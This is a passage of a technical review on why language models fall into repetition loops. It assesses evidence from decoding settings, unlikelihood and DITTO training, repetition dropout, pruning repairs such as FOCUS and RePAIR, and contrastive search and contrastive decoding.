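A penalty's success is weak evidence about why the learned probabilities favour a loop. Subtracting 23 from a logit will usually stop the next copy whether the high probability came from an overactive copying circuit, a correct inference that loops tend to continue, or a preference for predictable text. Switching truncation off is more informative because it makes locks impossible, so whether the loop ends depends on the model's own probabilities.

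Chen and Wang did this with 360 structured outputs from each of two models, allowing up to 3,000 tokens. The default settings use a temperature of 0.6 and truncation.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B outputs that looped to the limit | Llama-3.1-8B outputs that looped to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Pure sampling | 24 | 0 |

Most of the loops therefore did not require any token to become certain. The low temperature mattered more than truncation, and it can sustain a loop even while other tokens remain possible. If a loop token has a probability of 0.95 and there is only one alternative, a temperature of 0.6 raises that probability to 0.993. For a sentence of ten such tokens, the chance of completing another copy rises from 60% to 93%.

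The 24 loops from Qwen3-4B under pure sampling are the most important evidence here about causes. Nearly 7% of its outputs looped, compared with 0.22% for GPT-2 Large in Holtzman and colleagues' test, although that test used much shorter texts and ordinary web pages. People seldom repeat one data record for thousands of tokens, so Qwen3-4B must have learned to give loops too much probability, at least in structured text.

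Under pure sampling, loops last far longer in some models than in others. After 200 repetitions, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next one was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1 in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B. At those rates, a 20-token loop would have about a 98% chance of continuing for another 3,000 tokens in Qwen3-8B and almost no chance in Llama-3.2-3B. Both models use the same decoding rule, so the difference comes from what the networks learned.

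## What did training models against repetition show?

Repetition penalties work during text generation and don't change the model's weights. Retraining changes the probabilities the model has learned, so it can reduce loops even under greedy decoding. It therefore tests more directly whether the network causes repetition, although a successful result is harder to interpret than it seems.

### Unlikelihood training

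Welleck and colleagues added a term to the training loss that lowers the probability of chosen tokens, and called it unlikelihood. At each position in a human text, their token-level loss is

−log P(next token) − α × Σ log(1 − P(c)),

where the sum runs over every token *c* that has already appeared in the text, except the one that really comes next. The first part is the ordinary loss. The second part is close to zero while the used tokens have little probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches 1. The constant α sets its strength.

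The gradient gives the direction and size of the push on each logit in a training step. Suppose there is one used token to penalise and its probability is *q*. Let *m* = 1 − α*q*/(1 − *q*). For a token with probability *p*, the push is 1 − *mp* if it is the true next token and −*mp* if it is any other unpenalised token. The push on the used token is −(1 + α)*q*. In ordinary training, α = 0 and *m* = 1.

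In the song-lyrics example, suppose the author's next word is "Portuguese" and "Spanish" is the used token:

| Token | Probability | Push in ordinary training | Push with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Portuguese | 0.30 | +0.70 | +1.00 |
| German | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Latin | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The extra term pushes only "Spanish" down. If "Spanish" had a probability above 0.5, *m* would be negative, and the step would push "German" and "Latin" up as well.

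Human text contains hardly any loops, so a model trained only on human text never gets corrected for one. The sequence-level loss deals with this by using the model's own writing. The model reads 50 tokens of an article and writes 100 more by greedy decoding. The loss is then

−Σ log(1 − P(x)),

where the sum runs over every token *x* in a run of *n* tokens that had already occurred in the continuation. If the model writes "We're going to crash" twice, each word of the second copy adds to the loss. Welleck and colleagues applied this for 1,500 steps to models that they had already trained, using the original loss in about half of the steps.

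| Training | Duplicate runs of four words, greedy | Duplicate runs of four words, beam search | Top-ranked next word is a recent word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 62.7% | 25.64 |
| Token level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 57.7% | 26.91 |
| Sequence level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 60.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 55.9% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | | 48.7% | |

Perplexity on human text barely changed. The sequence-level loss also cut duplicates in a GPT-2 model from 50.6% to 4.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia articles only cut them to 46.0%, though it improved perplexity more, to 15.8 compared with 18.5 for the sequence-level loss.

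Crowdworkers who picked the more natural of two continuations preferred the model with both losses to the ordinary model in 41 of 50 comparisons when both used beam search. Its lead over the ordinary model with nucleus sampling was smaller, 47 to 33, and could be chance. A few language researchers, who did not know which model was which, preferred it to nucleus sampling by 30 to 6. The original human text still beat it by 46 to 26.

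### Is the likelihood objective at fault?

Welleck and colleagues concluded that the likelihood objective itself is a primary cause of degeneration. They pointed out that the ordinary loss depends on the whole distribution and very little on which token ranks first. It also evaluates only one next-token prediction at a time, always following human-written text, so small errors can build up when the model continues its own text.

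Both points are true, but neither means that the objective leads to the wrong probabilities, because the ordinary loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Under pure sampling, an ideal model trained this way would repeat itself as often as people do, but it might still loop under greedy decoding, as a perfect predictor of the biased coin does.

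The unlikelihood loss doesn't have this property. Suppose "Spanish" really does come next half the time. With α = 1, the model gets the ordinary credit when "Spanish" is right and twice the ordinary blame when it is wrong. If *r* is the true probability of the used token, the loss is lowest when the model gives it odds of

r / ((1 − r)(1 + α)).

For "Spanish", these odds are 1 to 2, which lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.33. "Portuguese" rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and overtakes it, so greedy decoding stops repeating. The model's probabilities were exactly right before this training, which removed the repeat by making them wrong. When only one token has already been used, the training is equivalent to building a presence penalty of log 2, about 0.69, into the weights.

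So repetition would have fallen whether or not the original probabilities were at fault. The other evidence was that the model's top-ranked word repeated a recent word more often than the actual next word in the text did, but even a model with perfect probabilities can show this gap. The gap also has little to do with loops. Sequence-level training cut duplicates under greedy decoding by more than two thirds, yet the top-ranked word still repeated a recent one 60.9% of the time.

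A fairer test would compare the total probability the model gives to recent words with how often people use them. The closest figures in the paper by Welleck and colleagues are for words sampled at random instead of the most probable words. On human text, the ordinary model drew a recent word 46.2% of the time with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and 51.1% with top-k sampling at *k* = 50. The human rate was 48.7%. These figures suggest that the model did not greatly overestimate the probability of recent words overall. Some caution is warranted, because a nucleus threshold of 0.3 gave only 33.9%, which is odd for a setting so close to greedy decoding.

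The retrained model also seems to overshoot, repeating itself less than people do. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, duplicates made up 1.5% of four-word sequences in the ordinary model's text and 0.07% in the retrained model's, which is about a ninth of the rate in human text. One would expect this from a loss that penalizes wrong repeats twice.

The penalty can also reduce repetition without targeting it. When the sequence-level loss penalised a random 10% of the words the model had written, duplicates under greedy decoding fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. The drop may be partly because the model's text was so repetitive that a random word was often a repeated one. Penalising a random 90% had no effect on duplicates under greedy decoding.

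Guan and Huang (2023) make a more defensible version of the complaint about the objective. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, they argue that models trained on likelihood learn simple repetitive patterns faster than other patterns. A model that isn't fully trained would then overestimate repeats, even though the objective would eventually correct the error. Their remedy penalises the output of an early, half-trained copy of the model where that copy wrongly predicts a repeat. It reduced repetition on two datasets and kept the text fluent. On this view, models overestimate repeats because of the order in which they learn patterns, and longer or better training should reduce the error.

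### Training against repeated sentences

DITTO, the method that Xu and colleagues designed, goes after self-reinforcement directly. They took a sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's 1,536-token window, and trained the model to lower the probability of each new copy. The loss for a token in the *n*th copy is

−log(1 − |P(n) − λ × P(n − 1)|),

where P(*n*) is the token's probability in that copy and P(*n* − 1) its probability in the copy before, which the training step treats as fixed. The loss is zero when each probability is λ times the previous one. With λ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next, then 0.1, and about 0.0004 after ten. Half of the 10,000 fine-tuning steps used this loss and half used the ordinary one.

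Xu and colleagues compared DITTO with unlikelihood training and with ScaleGrad, a method that strengthens the training signal for words that are new to the text. They scored quality with MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1. It converts each text to a list of numbers, groups similar texts, and compares how the generated and human texts are spread across the groups. All results below are for greedy decoding.

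| Training | Duplicate runs of four words | Duplicate sentences | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 | 26.98 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 | 25.95 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 5.2% | 0.74 | 25.84 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 0.77 | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | | |

Unlikelihood training at both the token and sequence levels removed the most repetition, but it scored worse on MAUVE than the token-level version, which left nearly four times as many duplicates. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score to text that often had little to do with the prompt. Human judges agreed with the MAUVE ranking and preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons.

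The two methods also changed the model in different ways. When Xu and colleagues fed the retrained models repeated copies of a sentence, the sentence's probability still rose with almost every copy after unlikelihood training, but fell quickly after DITTO. Yet the unlikelihood-trained model produced few duplicates despite this self-reinforcement, while the DITTO model, which had lost it, produced 22%.

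The difference between starting to repeat and continuing to repeat probably explains this. Sequence-level unlikelihood penalises the first repeated phrase, so a model trained that way seldom repeats itself enough for self-reinforcement to matter. DITTO makes a model less likely to keep repeating a sentence it has already repeated, but does less to stop it from reusing phrases. This explanation is not certain, because the duplicate count includes phrases that recur far apart as well as true loops, and the outputs were only 100 tokens long.

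It is also doubtful that models learn a general lesson from DITTO. When Xu and colleagues trained with repeated passages of only 150 tokens, the probability of another copy stayed low at first but gradually rose again in longer texts. With a looser loss that penalized only probabilities above the target, the probability of a second copy fell almost to zero, and the model's MAUVE score fell to 0.66.

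Changing the decoding rule helped far more than any of this retraining. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the ordinary model scored 0.94 on MAUVE and produced 1.4% duplicates. DITTO raised the score to 0.96. The learned probabilities were already adequate for generating good short passages, which fits Holtzman and colleagues' results with GPT-2 Large.

### Does repetition come from the training text?

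Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blamed language itself. They analysed a simple model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. Let *B* be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, and let *s* be the average number of words that can follow a given word. They measure the tendency to repeat by

R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) / s^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

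The term tr(*B*^(2*k*)) adds up each word's chance of recurring after 2*k* steps, enough to go twice round a loop of *k* words. Dividing by *s*^*k* accounts for the number of other paths the text could take. Under greedy decoding each word has only one successor, so *s* is 1, the terms need not shrink, and *R* can be infinite. If ten words can follow each word, each extra word in the loop divides the term by another factor of ten.

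From this they derived an upper limit on *R* that rises with a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities that it follows each of the other words. If "the" follows "in" with probability 0.3, "of" with 0.25 and "on" with 0.35, those three words add 0.9 to its inflow. Generated text easily returns to a high-inflow word and can then repeat the same sequence. Their remedy merges a high-inflow word and a word it tends to follow into a single token, so the text moves from one word to a high-inflow word less often.

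The analysis also implies that truncation alone cannot reduce repetition and can make it worse, because it concentrates the probability on fewer words. The tests on GPT-2 support this. But the result is only an upper limit on how bad repetition could be, and it assumes a model that predicts each word from just the one before. Such a model cannot have self-reinforcement, since the tenth copy of a sentence is exactly as likely as the second. Fu and colleagues extended the result to models that differ from this one by small random amounts, but that does not cover a probability that rises steadily with each copy.

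Later tests counted against the inflow theory in particular. For each of 13 models, Vera Zúñiga checked the token on which greedy chains with a two-token window most often ended. In 12 of them, that token was in the top tenth for inflow, as the theory predicts, but common words have high inflow simply because they are common. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the end token had higher inflow in only one model.

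Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attributed models' repetition to repetition in their training text. They took five collections, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and court opinions, sorted the passages in each by how repetitive they were, and divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a small GPT-2 model on each part and tested it on the same openings with greedy decoding. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The output was also more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

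Sorting text by repetition also sorts it by other features, since lists and technical passages repeat more than stories do. Li and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the complete collections. Their method, repetition dropout, finds pairs of tokens that occur more than once in a training passage and hides a random 60% of them from the network's attention. If an article mentions "Burton Watson" twice, the network often has to predict the second mention without access to the first. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens.

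| Training on Wikipedia | Duplicate runs of four tokens, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.6% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.7% | 23.50 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 2.1% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 0.3% | |

The effect was large, with duplicates on web pages falling from 67.9% to 11.1%. The control showed that hiding arbitrary tokens would not have been enough. The models still trained on the ordinary likelihood loss, so that loss does not have to produce repetitive text under greedy decoding.

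The success of repetition dropout fits an explanation based on copying circuits at least as well as one based on the training data. The method left the training text unchanged, repeats included, and the network still had to predict every repeated word. But it interfered with the network's ability to learn to predict those words by looking back at earlier text, which is the kind of copying that induction heads perform.

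Hiding the repeats raised the model's perplexity on human writing by about 29%, so copying is useful for prediction, and training for likelihood encourages a model to learn it. Li and colleagues looked at 300 repeated pairs and found that nearly half were grammatical, such as a preposition with an article, while the rest were split about equally between words tied to the topic and stock phrases. Hiding the earlier copy made a noticeable difference only for the topic words. A network therefore learns to copy mainly because texts repeat the words for their topic, as an article about *Homarus gammarus* repeats that name.

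### Do the other remedies work the same way?

Li and colleagues argue that the earlier training methods all work because they penalise repetition in the training data. They tested this by applying two of the methods only to repeated words, and then only to the same number of randomly chosen words. Without either method, duplicates made up 32.6%.

| Method | Applied to all its usual words | Only to the repeated ones | To a random selection of equal size |
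|---|---|---|---|
| Merging high-inflow pairs | 28.4% | 27.1% | 37.6% |
| ScaleGrad | 4.4% | 6.9% | 10.9% |

The result is convincing for Fu and colleagues' method, because merging only the repeated pairs worked as well as merging all of them, and merging random pairs made matters worse. It is not convincing for ScaleGrad, because selecting words at random removed two thirds of the duplicates, which was most of the reduction achieved by selecting repeated words. Any penalty on words from earlier in the text discourages reuse to some degree, and this may be the common factor.

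They did not run this check on unlikelihood training or DITTO. When they tried DITTO on the small GPT-2 model, it had little effect, and duplicates fell only to 28.3%. Xu and colleagues had halved duplicates on a larger model.

Li and colleagues also tested whether newer models have the same problem. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the effect of instruction tuning depended on the data. The model had 38.5% duplicates on Wikipedia text, which dropped to 8.9% after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions. When Li and colleagues added 50,000 Wikipedia passages in the same format, the figure was 32.3%.

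They conclude that instruction tuning reduces repetition because instruction data contains few repeats. The comparison is evidence against the question-and-answer format itself being the cause. But Alpaca's answers are also short and complete, and a model that has learned to end its answers generates less text in which it could loop. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of fewer repeats in the data.

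### The same text can produce different networks

Models that learned from the same text can differ in how much they repeat, so the training text can't be the whole explanation. Vera Zúñiga tested 17 existing models with the two-token test, in which Pythia models often got stuck and GPT-Neo models rarely did. RWKV and Mamba, two families that aren't transformers, learned from the same collection of text. At about 150 million parameters, neither got stuck from any of the 96 random starts, while Pythia got stuck from 43% of them. GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia, so the type of network can't explain the difference between those two.

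The census therefore shows that the training text and the number of parameters alone do not determine the result of this test. It doesn't show what else does, because the families also differ in how they split text into tokens, in the order of the training data and in the training settings. Eight of the 17 models often got stuck, including some outside the Pythia family, but among the families trained on that collection, only Pythia did.

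Vera Zúñiga also cautions that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment like Li and colleagues', which changed the training and measured the result. Repetition in the training text may well be a cause even if it isn't sufficient. The census includes one natural experiment on the data, a Pythia model trained on a version of the collection with near-duplicate documents removed. It got stuck from 43% of starts, compared with 46% for the standard version. But the deduplicated collection was smaller, so the model went through it about one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back.

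The test is fragile. Nine tokens of prompt were enough to shift the outcome across most of its range, and a window of 16 tokens eliminated the effect in four of six models.

Pruning provides stronger evidence about the network. It removes parts of a trained model so that the model needs fewer resources to run, and some fine-tuning usually follows to repair the damage. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) pruned a Llama model, fine-tuned it on Alpaca and had it continue Wikipedia articles for 200 tokens. They counted an output as looping when a single repeated phrase made up most of it.

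| Model | Nucleus sampling at 0.9 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned within layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The pruned models had the same initial training and were then trained on the low-repetition Alpaca data that had helped Llama 2, yet they looped more than twice as often. Damage to the network can evidently increase looping without extra repetition in the training text.

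### Entry and persistence in pruned models

Lee and colleagues treat entering a loop and staying in it as separate risks. If *R* is the chance that the text enters a loop before it ends, ρ the highest chance of staying in the loop at any one step, and ℓ the number of steps the loop must last to dominate the text, then they put the chance of a looping output at no more than

R × ρ^ℓ.

Suppose *R* is 0.2 and ℓ is 60. The limit is about 11% with ρ = 0.99 and about 0.9% with ρ = 0.95. Halving *R*, the chance of entering a loop, would only halve the limit. A small reduction in persistence should therefore help more than a large reduction in entry. However, the formula allows for only one loop per text, and a text that escapes from one loop can enter another.

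Under nucleus sampling, a model can leave a loop only if the nucleus contains a token that doesn't continue it. If the tokens that continue the loop have a total probability of *a* and the other tokens in the nucleus have a total of *e*, the chance of staying in the loop is *a*/(*a* + *e*), which is 1 when *e* is zero.

To test how much the start of a loop matters, Lee and colleagues found where each looping output of the unpruned model first began to repeat, replaced two tokens there with likely alternatives, and let the model continue. Looping fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. The drop under nucleus sampling is weak evidence, because a fresh random continuation would usually have avoided the loop without any replacement. Greedy decoding would have produced the same loop again, so replacing the two tokens did prevent about 60% of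 those loops, though the model still looped in the other 40% of cases.

They then designed two training methods for pruned models. The usual repair is distillation, which trains the pruned model to match the unpruned model's probabilities. FOCUS, the first of their methods, changes the weight of each token in that comparison to

w = q^β + (1 − q)^γ,

where *q* is the unpruned model's probability for it. With β and γ both set to 2, for example, a token at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.82 and one at 0.5 gets 0.5, so the pruned model concentrates on matching what the original was sure about. RePAIR works at the point where a loop begins. It takes a looping continuation from the pruned model and a good one from the unpruned model, both starting just before the first repeat, and uses the loss

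max(0, margin + L(good) − L(looping)),

where L is the average negative log-probability per token. The loss reaches zero once the good continuation is more probable by the required margin. Unlikelihood training says only what to avoid, whereas this also supplies something to write.

The next table shows the share of outputs that looped for two pruned models, with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and 100 tokens of text. An output counted as looping if a repeated phrase made up at least 30% of it.

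| Repair after pruning | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Distillation and token-level unlikelihood | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Distillation and DITTO | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Distillation and RePAIR | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The older methods helped only slightly on the smaller model and not at all on the larger one, where the differences are small enough to be chance. FOCUS has no penalty on repetition, but it removed about three quarters of the loops on the smaller model by training the pruned model to copy the original more closely where the original was confident. This suggests that errors introduced by pruning caused the extra loops. FOCUS alone also raised perplexity slightly, from 21.7 to 22.3.

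Training reduced persistence but did not eliminate it. When Lee and colleagues repeated a sentence ten times, the chance of the model continuing the repetition rose quickly to a high level after ordinary distillation. It rose more slowly after FOCUS, and adding RePAIR lowered it further.

Direct preference optimisation, a simpler relative of RePAIR, trains a model on pairs of complete outputs to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In a test without distillation, it reduced duplicate runs of four tokens from 9.7% to 6.5%, while RePAIR reduced them to 5.5%. Cardoso and colleagues trained their document-reading models with looping transcriptions as the rejected examples, which cut degeneration by up to 87.6%. Their two finished models looped on 0.4% and 0.2% of pages.

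### Which causal claims hold up?

Several of these methods changed only the weights, kept greedy decoding, and removed most of the repetition, so the learned probabilities help cause greedy loops. The methods would have worked even if the original probabilities had been perfect, because a loss that makes repeats less likely than they are in human text also stops greedy decoding from choosing them. Better evidence that the probabilities are wrong comes from models that loop too much when tokens are drawn at random, such as Qwen3-4B under pure sampling and the pruned Llama models.

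Models learn to copy because of the training objective and the data together, which mostly resolves the dispute over which one causes repetition. A likelihood loss rewards whatever helps predict the text, and human text repeats names and phrases often enough that copying helps. If either the reward or the repeats were removed, training would encourage copying less. But neither the objective nor the data explains why greedy output contains ten times as much repetition as human text. Part of that excess comes from greedy decoding, and part depends on the weights a particular network ends up with, which is why pruning can double the rate of looping without any change to the original training.

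The experiments all compare repetitive text with less repetitive text. Repetitive text is nearly always more predictable, so a penalty on repeats would suppress both a tendency to copy and a tendency to produce predictable text. The experiments therefore don't directly test whether models have the second tendency. Separating the two would require training pairs that differ in predictability but contain equally few repeats.

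## What do contrastive search and contrastive decoding show?

Contrastive search and contrastive decoding are different methods, both from 2022. Contrastive search uses one model and avoids tokens that resemble earlier ones. Contrastive decoding uses two models and picks tokens that are much more likely under a strong model than under a weak one. Each came with a theory about why models repeat themselves, and the results support one theory better than the other.

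### How contrastive search works

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, proposed contrastive search as an alternative to random sampling. At each step the program takes the *k* most likely tokens, usually between 3 and 10, and chooses the token *v* with the highest value of

(1 − α) × P(v | context) − α × max s(h(v), h(x)),

where the maximum runs over every token *x* already in the text. Here *h* is a token's representation, the list of numbers that the network's last layer produces at that position. To get a candidate's representation, the program adds the candidate to the text and runs the network again. The function *s* is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With α = 0 the rule is greedy decoding, and the usual setting is about 0.6.

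In the song-lyrics example, "Spanish" has already appeared, so its representation is probably close to an earlier one. The table shows this step with invented similarities and α = 0.6. The last two columns show what happens if all the representations are nearly the same.

| Next token | Probability | Highest similarity | Score | Similarity if crowded | Score if crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
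| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.34 | 0.97 | −0.38 |
| Portuguese | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.96 | −0.46 |
| German | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.27 | 0.96 | −0.52 |

Contrastive search normally picks "Portuguese". When the token representations are crowded close together, the penalty lowers every candidate's score by about the same amount, so the method picks the most probable token, just as greedy decoding does.

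Contrastive search uses probabilities rather than logits, which limits a loop token's lead over other candidates. Even a token with a probability of almost 1 leads the others by at most 0.4 before the penalty. Another candidate can overtake it if its similarity to earlier tokens is lower by 0.67, whether the odds in favour of the loop are a hundred to one or a million to one. But few candidates are likely to differ that much from every earlier token. Contrastive search is therefore probably most effective early, before self-reinforcement has made the loop token nearly certain.

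### Do crowded representations cause loops?

Su and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the representations of different tokens in a sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95. Researchers call this anisotropy, because the representations occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. Su and colleagues argued that anisotropy was an underlying cause of degeneration, since such similar representations could lead a model to produce the same tokens at different steps.

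Identical representations would give identical predictions, because the network computes its logits from them, but representations with a high cosine similarity can still give different predictions. For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. If the final matrix ignores the first number and favours "Spanish" when the second is positive and "Portuguese" when it is negative, the two lists lead to different tokens.

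To spread the representations out, Su and colleagues added a term to the training loss and called the method SimCTG. For each pair of different positions in a text, the added loss is

max(0, ρ − 1 + s),

where *s* is the similarity of the two representations. They set ρ to 0.5, so the loss penalises any pair with a similarity above 0.5. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles with and without this term, and compared both versions with unlikelihood training. The table gives the share of duplicate runs of four tokens in continuations of 128 tokens.

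| Fine-tuning | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling at 0.95 | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.1% | 0.4% | 32.4% |
| SimCTG | 60.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 8.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Human text scored 0.3%, and SimCTG with contrastive search matched that. Raters gave its text 3.25 out of 5 for coherence and 3.57 for fluency, compared with 2.96 and 3.34 for the same model with nucleus sampling. Su and colleagues presented these results as support for their diagnosis.

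The first column is strong evidence against it, though. SimCTG spread out the representations and slightly improved perplexity, from 24.3 to 23.8, but greedy decoding still produced almost as many duplicates as before. With beam search, duplicates fell only from 66.6% to 64.6%. In one example, the similarities between tokens in the prompt were low, as intended, but beam search still repeatedly wrote that a game's graphics were "too simplistic".

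The ordinary model's results with nucleus sampling are also evidence against the idea that crowded representations cause repetition. Its representations were crowded, yet it repeated itself about as little as people do. So SimCTG's main effect was to make contrastive search work, by spreading out the representations so that the similarity penalty could distinguish between candidates.

### Loops without crowding

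A larger survey then removed most of the basis for the diagnosis. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier (2022) measured crowding in 38 existing models, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text in 16 languages. They found clear crowding only in the two smaller English GPT-2 models. Their measure, isotropy, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between token representations in a text, so a low score means crowding. GPT-2 Small scored 0.10, Medium 0.25, Large 0.70 and XL 0.72. Earlier work, including the paper that introduced SimCTG, had generalised from GPT-2 Small.

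If crowding caused loops, GPT-2 Large should have been mostly free of them. Su and Collier had the model continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They measured diversity by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that were not duplicates.

| Decoding rule, GPT-2 Large | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.4% | 0.08 |
| Beam search | 4.0% | 0.05 |
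| Typical sampling | 88.0% | 0.50 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 91.3% | 0.90 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.95 | 93.6% | 0.88 |
| Contrastive search | 92.5% | 0.87 |

A text scores about 5.4% on diversity if roughly 62% of its pairs, 62% of its triples and 62% of its runs of four are duplicates. GPT-2 Large therefore looped badly under greedy decoding, as it had in Holtzman and colleagues' tests, even though the supposed cause was absent. Contrastive search fixed the loops without retraining.

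Crowding is therefore not necessary for loops, and removing it is not enough to stop them. It might contribute a little, since duplicates fell by about two percentage points after SimCTG. The finding that only two models are crowded is less certain, because *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports crowding in many transformers, including ones trained on images and audio, and links it to attention that concentrates on a few positions. The disagreement may come partly from which layer the researchers measured, since Su and Collier's main results use the last layer, and they found quite different patterns in the middle ones. Even if crowding is common, the SimCTG experiment shows that a model can lose most of it in the last layer and still loop.

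Researchers still rely on the diagnosis despite this evidence. *news-crawler-LM* (2026) describes a small new model for collecting news from web pages, whose training includes the SimCTG loss to reduce repetition. The results for GPT-2 Small suggest that the loss will make little difference unless the developers also use contrastive search.

### What contrastive search does show

Contrastive search is deterministic, so it always produces the same text from the same prompt. Its success shows that a model can avoid loops without random sampling. The problem with greedy decoding is therefore that it always takes the most probable token, rather than its determinism.

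Human raters also preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling on GPT-2 Large, by 64% to 20%. When they compared contrastive search with human text, 20% preferred contrastive search, 22% preferred the human text and the rest were undecided. In 12 of the 16 languages, raters had no clear preference between contrastive search and human writing, although those continuations were at most 64 tokens long.

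Contrastive search seems to do less damage to useful repetition than a strong repetition penalty does. With α lowered to 0.4, a code-writing model with 2 billion parameters solved 22.0% of a set of programming problems, compared with 18.9% under beam search and 11.0% under nucleus sampling. A token's representation depends partly on its context, so it probably changes more when a variable name is reused in a new line of code than when a passage is copied exactly.

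None of this explains why the loop token was so probable, and neither does the success of a repetition penalty.

### How contrastive decoding works

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from a different idea: that repetition is a fault that weak models have to a greater degree than strong ones. If so, subtracting a weak model's preferences from a strong model's should remove it. They call the strong model the expert and the weak one the amateur. The score of a token is

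log P(expert) − log P(amateur),

but only for tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a tenth of that of its most likely token. The method rules out all other tokens, and a beam search looks for the text with the highest total score.

Suppose the amateur in the song-lyrics example is more inclined to repeat "Spanish" than the expert:

| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
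| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| Portuguese | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| German | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Latin | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

All four tokens are plausible enough to be considered, though "Latin" only barely, and contrastive decoding picks "Portuguese". In Li and colleagues' own example, the expert's most likely tokens included "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which had already appeared, and greedy decoding repeated them. Contrastive decoding picked "1961", a correct date that the expert gave a probability of only 0.1.

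The plausibility rule is essential because a ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. In the same context, the meaningless token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the expert and 8 in 100 trillion under the amateur, which gave it the highest score. Without the rule, the text's MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The rule also preserves easy predictions. Both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was almost zero, but no other token was plausible enough to replace it.

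The same rule also protects loops. If the expert gives the loop's next token more than ten times the probability of any other, the rule leaves only that token, so the amateur can't affect the choice. Min-p sampling with a ratio of 0.1 locks into a loop under exactly the same condition. Beam search may still switch to another partial text that has not started to loop, but contrastive decoding must work mostly by preventing loops from becoming established.

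### How well it removes repetition

Li and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on GPT-2 XL, with GPT-2 Small as the amateur, and on OPT models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, with a 125-million-parameter OPT as the amateur. The models wrote 256 tokens to continue each 32-word opening. When GPT-2 XL continued Wikipedia articles, 71.8% of its four-token sequences were duplicates under greedy decoding, 1.1% under nucleus sampling and 0.4% under contrastive decoding.

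Raters found contrastive decoding more coherent than nucleus sampling on those articles by 71% to 20%, and more fluent by 55% to 37%. But on stories by GPT-2 XL, raters found nucleus sampling more fluent by 49% to 40%.

Contrastive decoding, like contrastive search, did not need random sampling to avoid repetition. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrastive scores instead of searching for the highest one, the Wikipedia text became somewhat more repetitive, with diversity falling from 0.89 to 0.81. Searching for the best-scoring text can therefore produce varied writing if the score is something other than probability.

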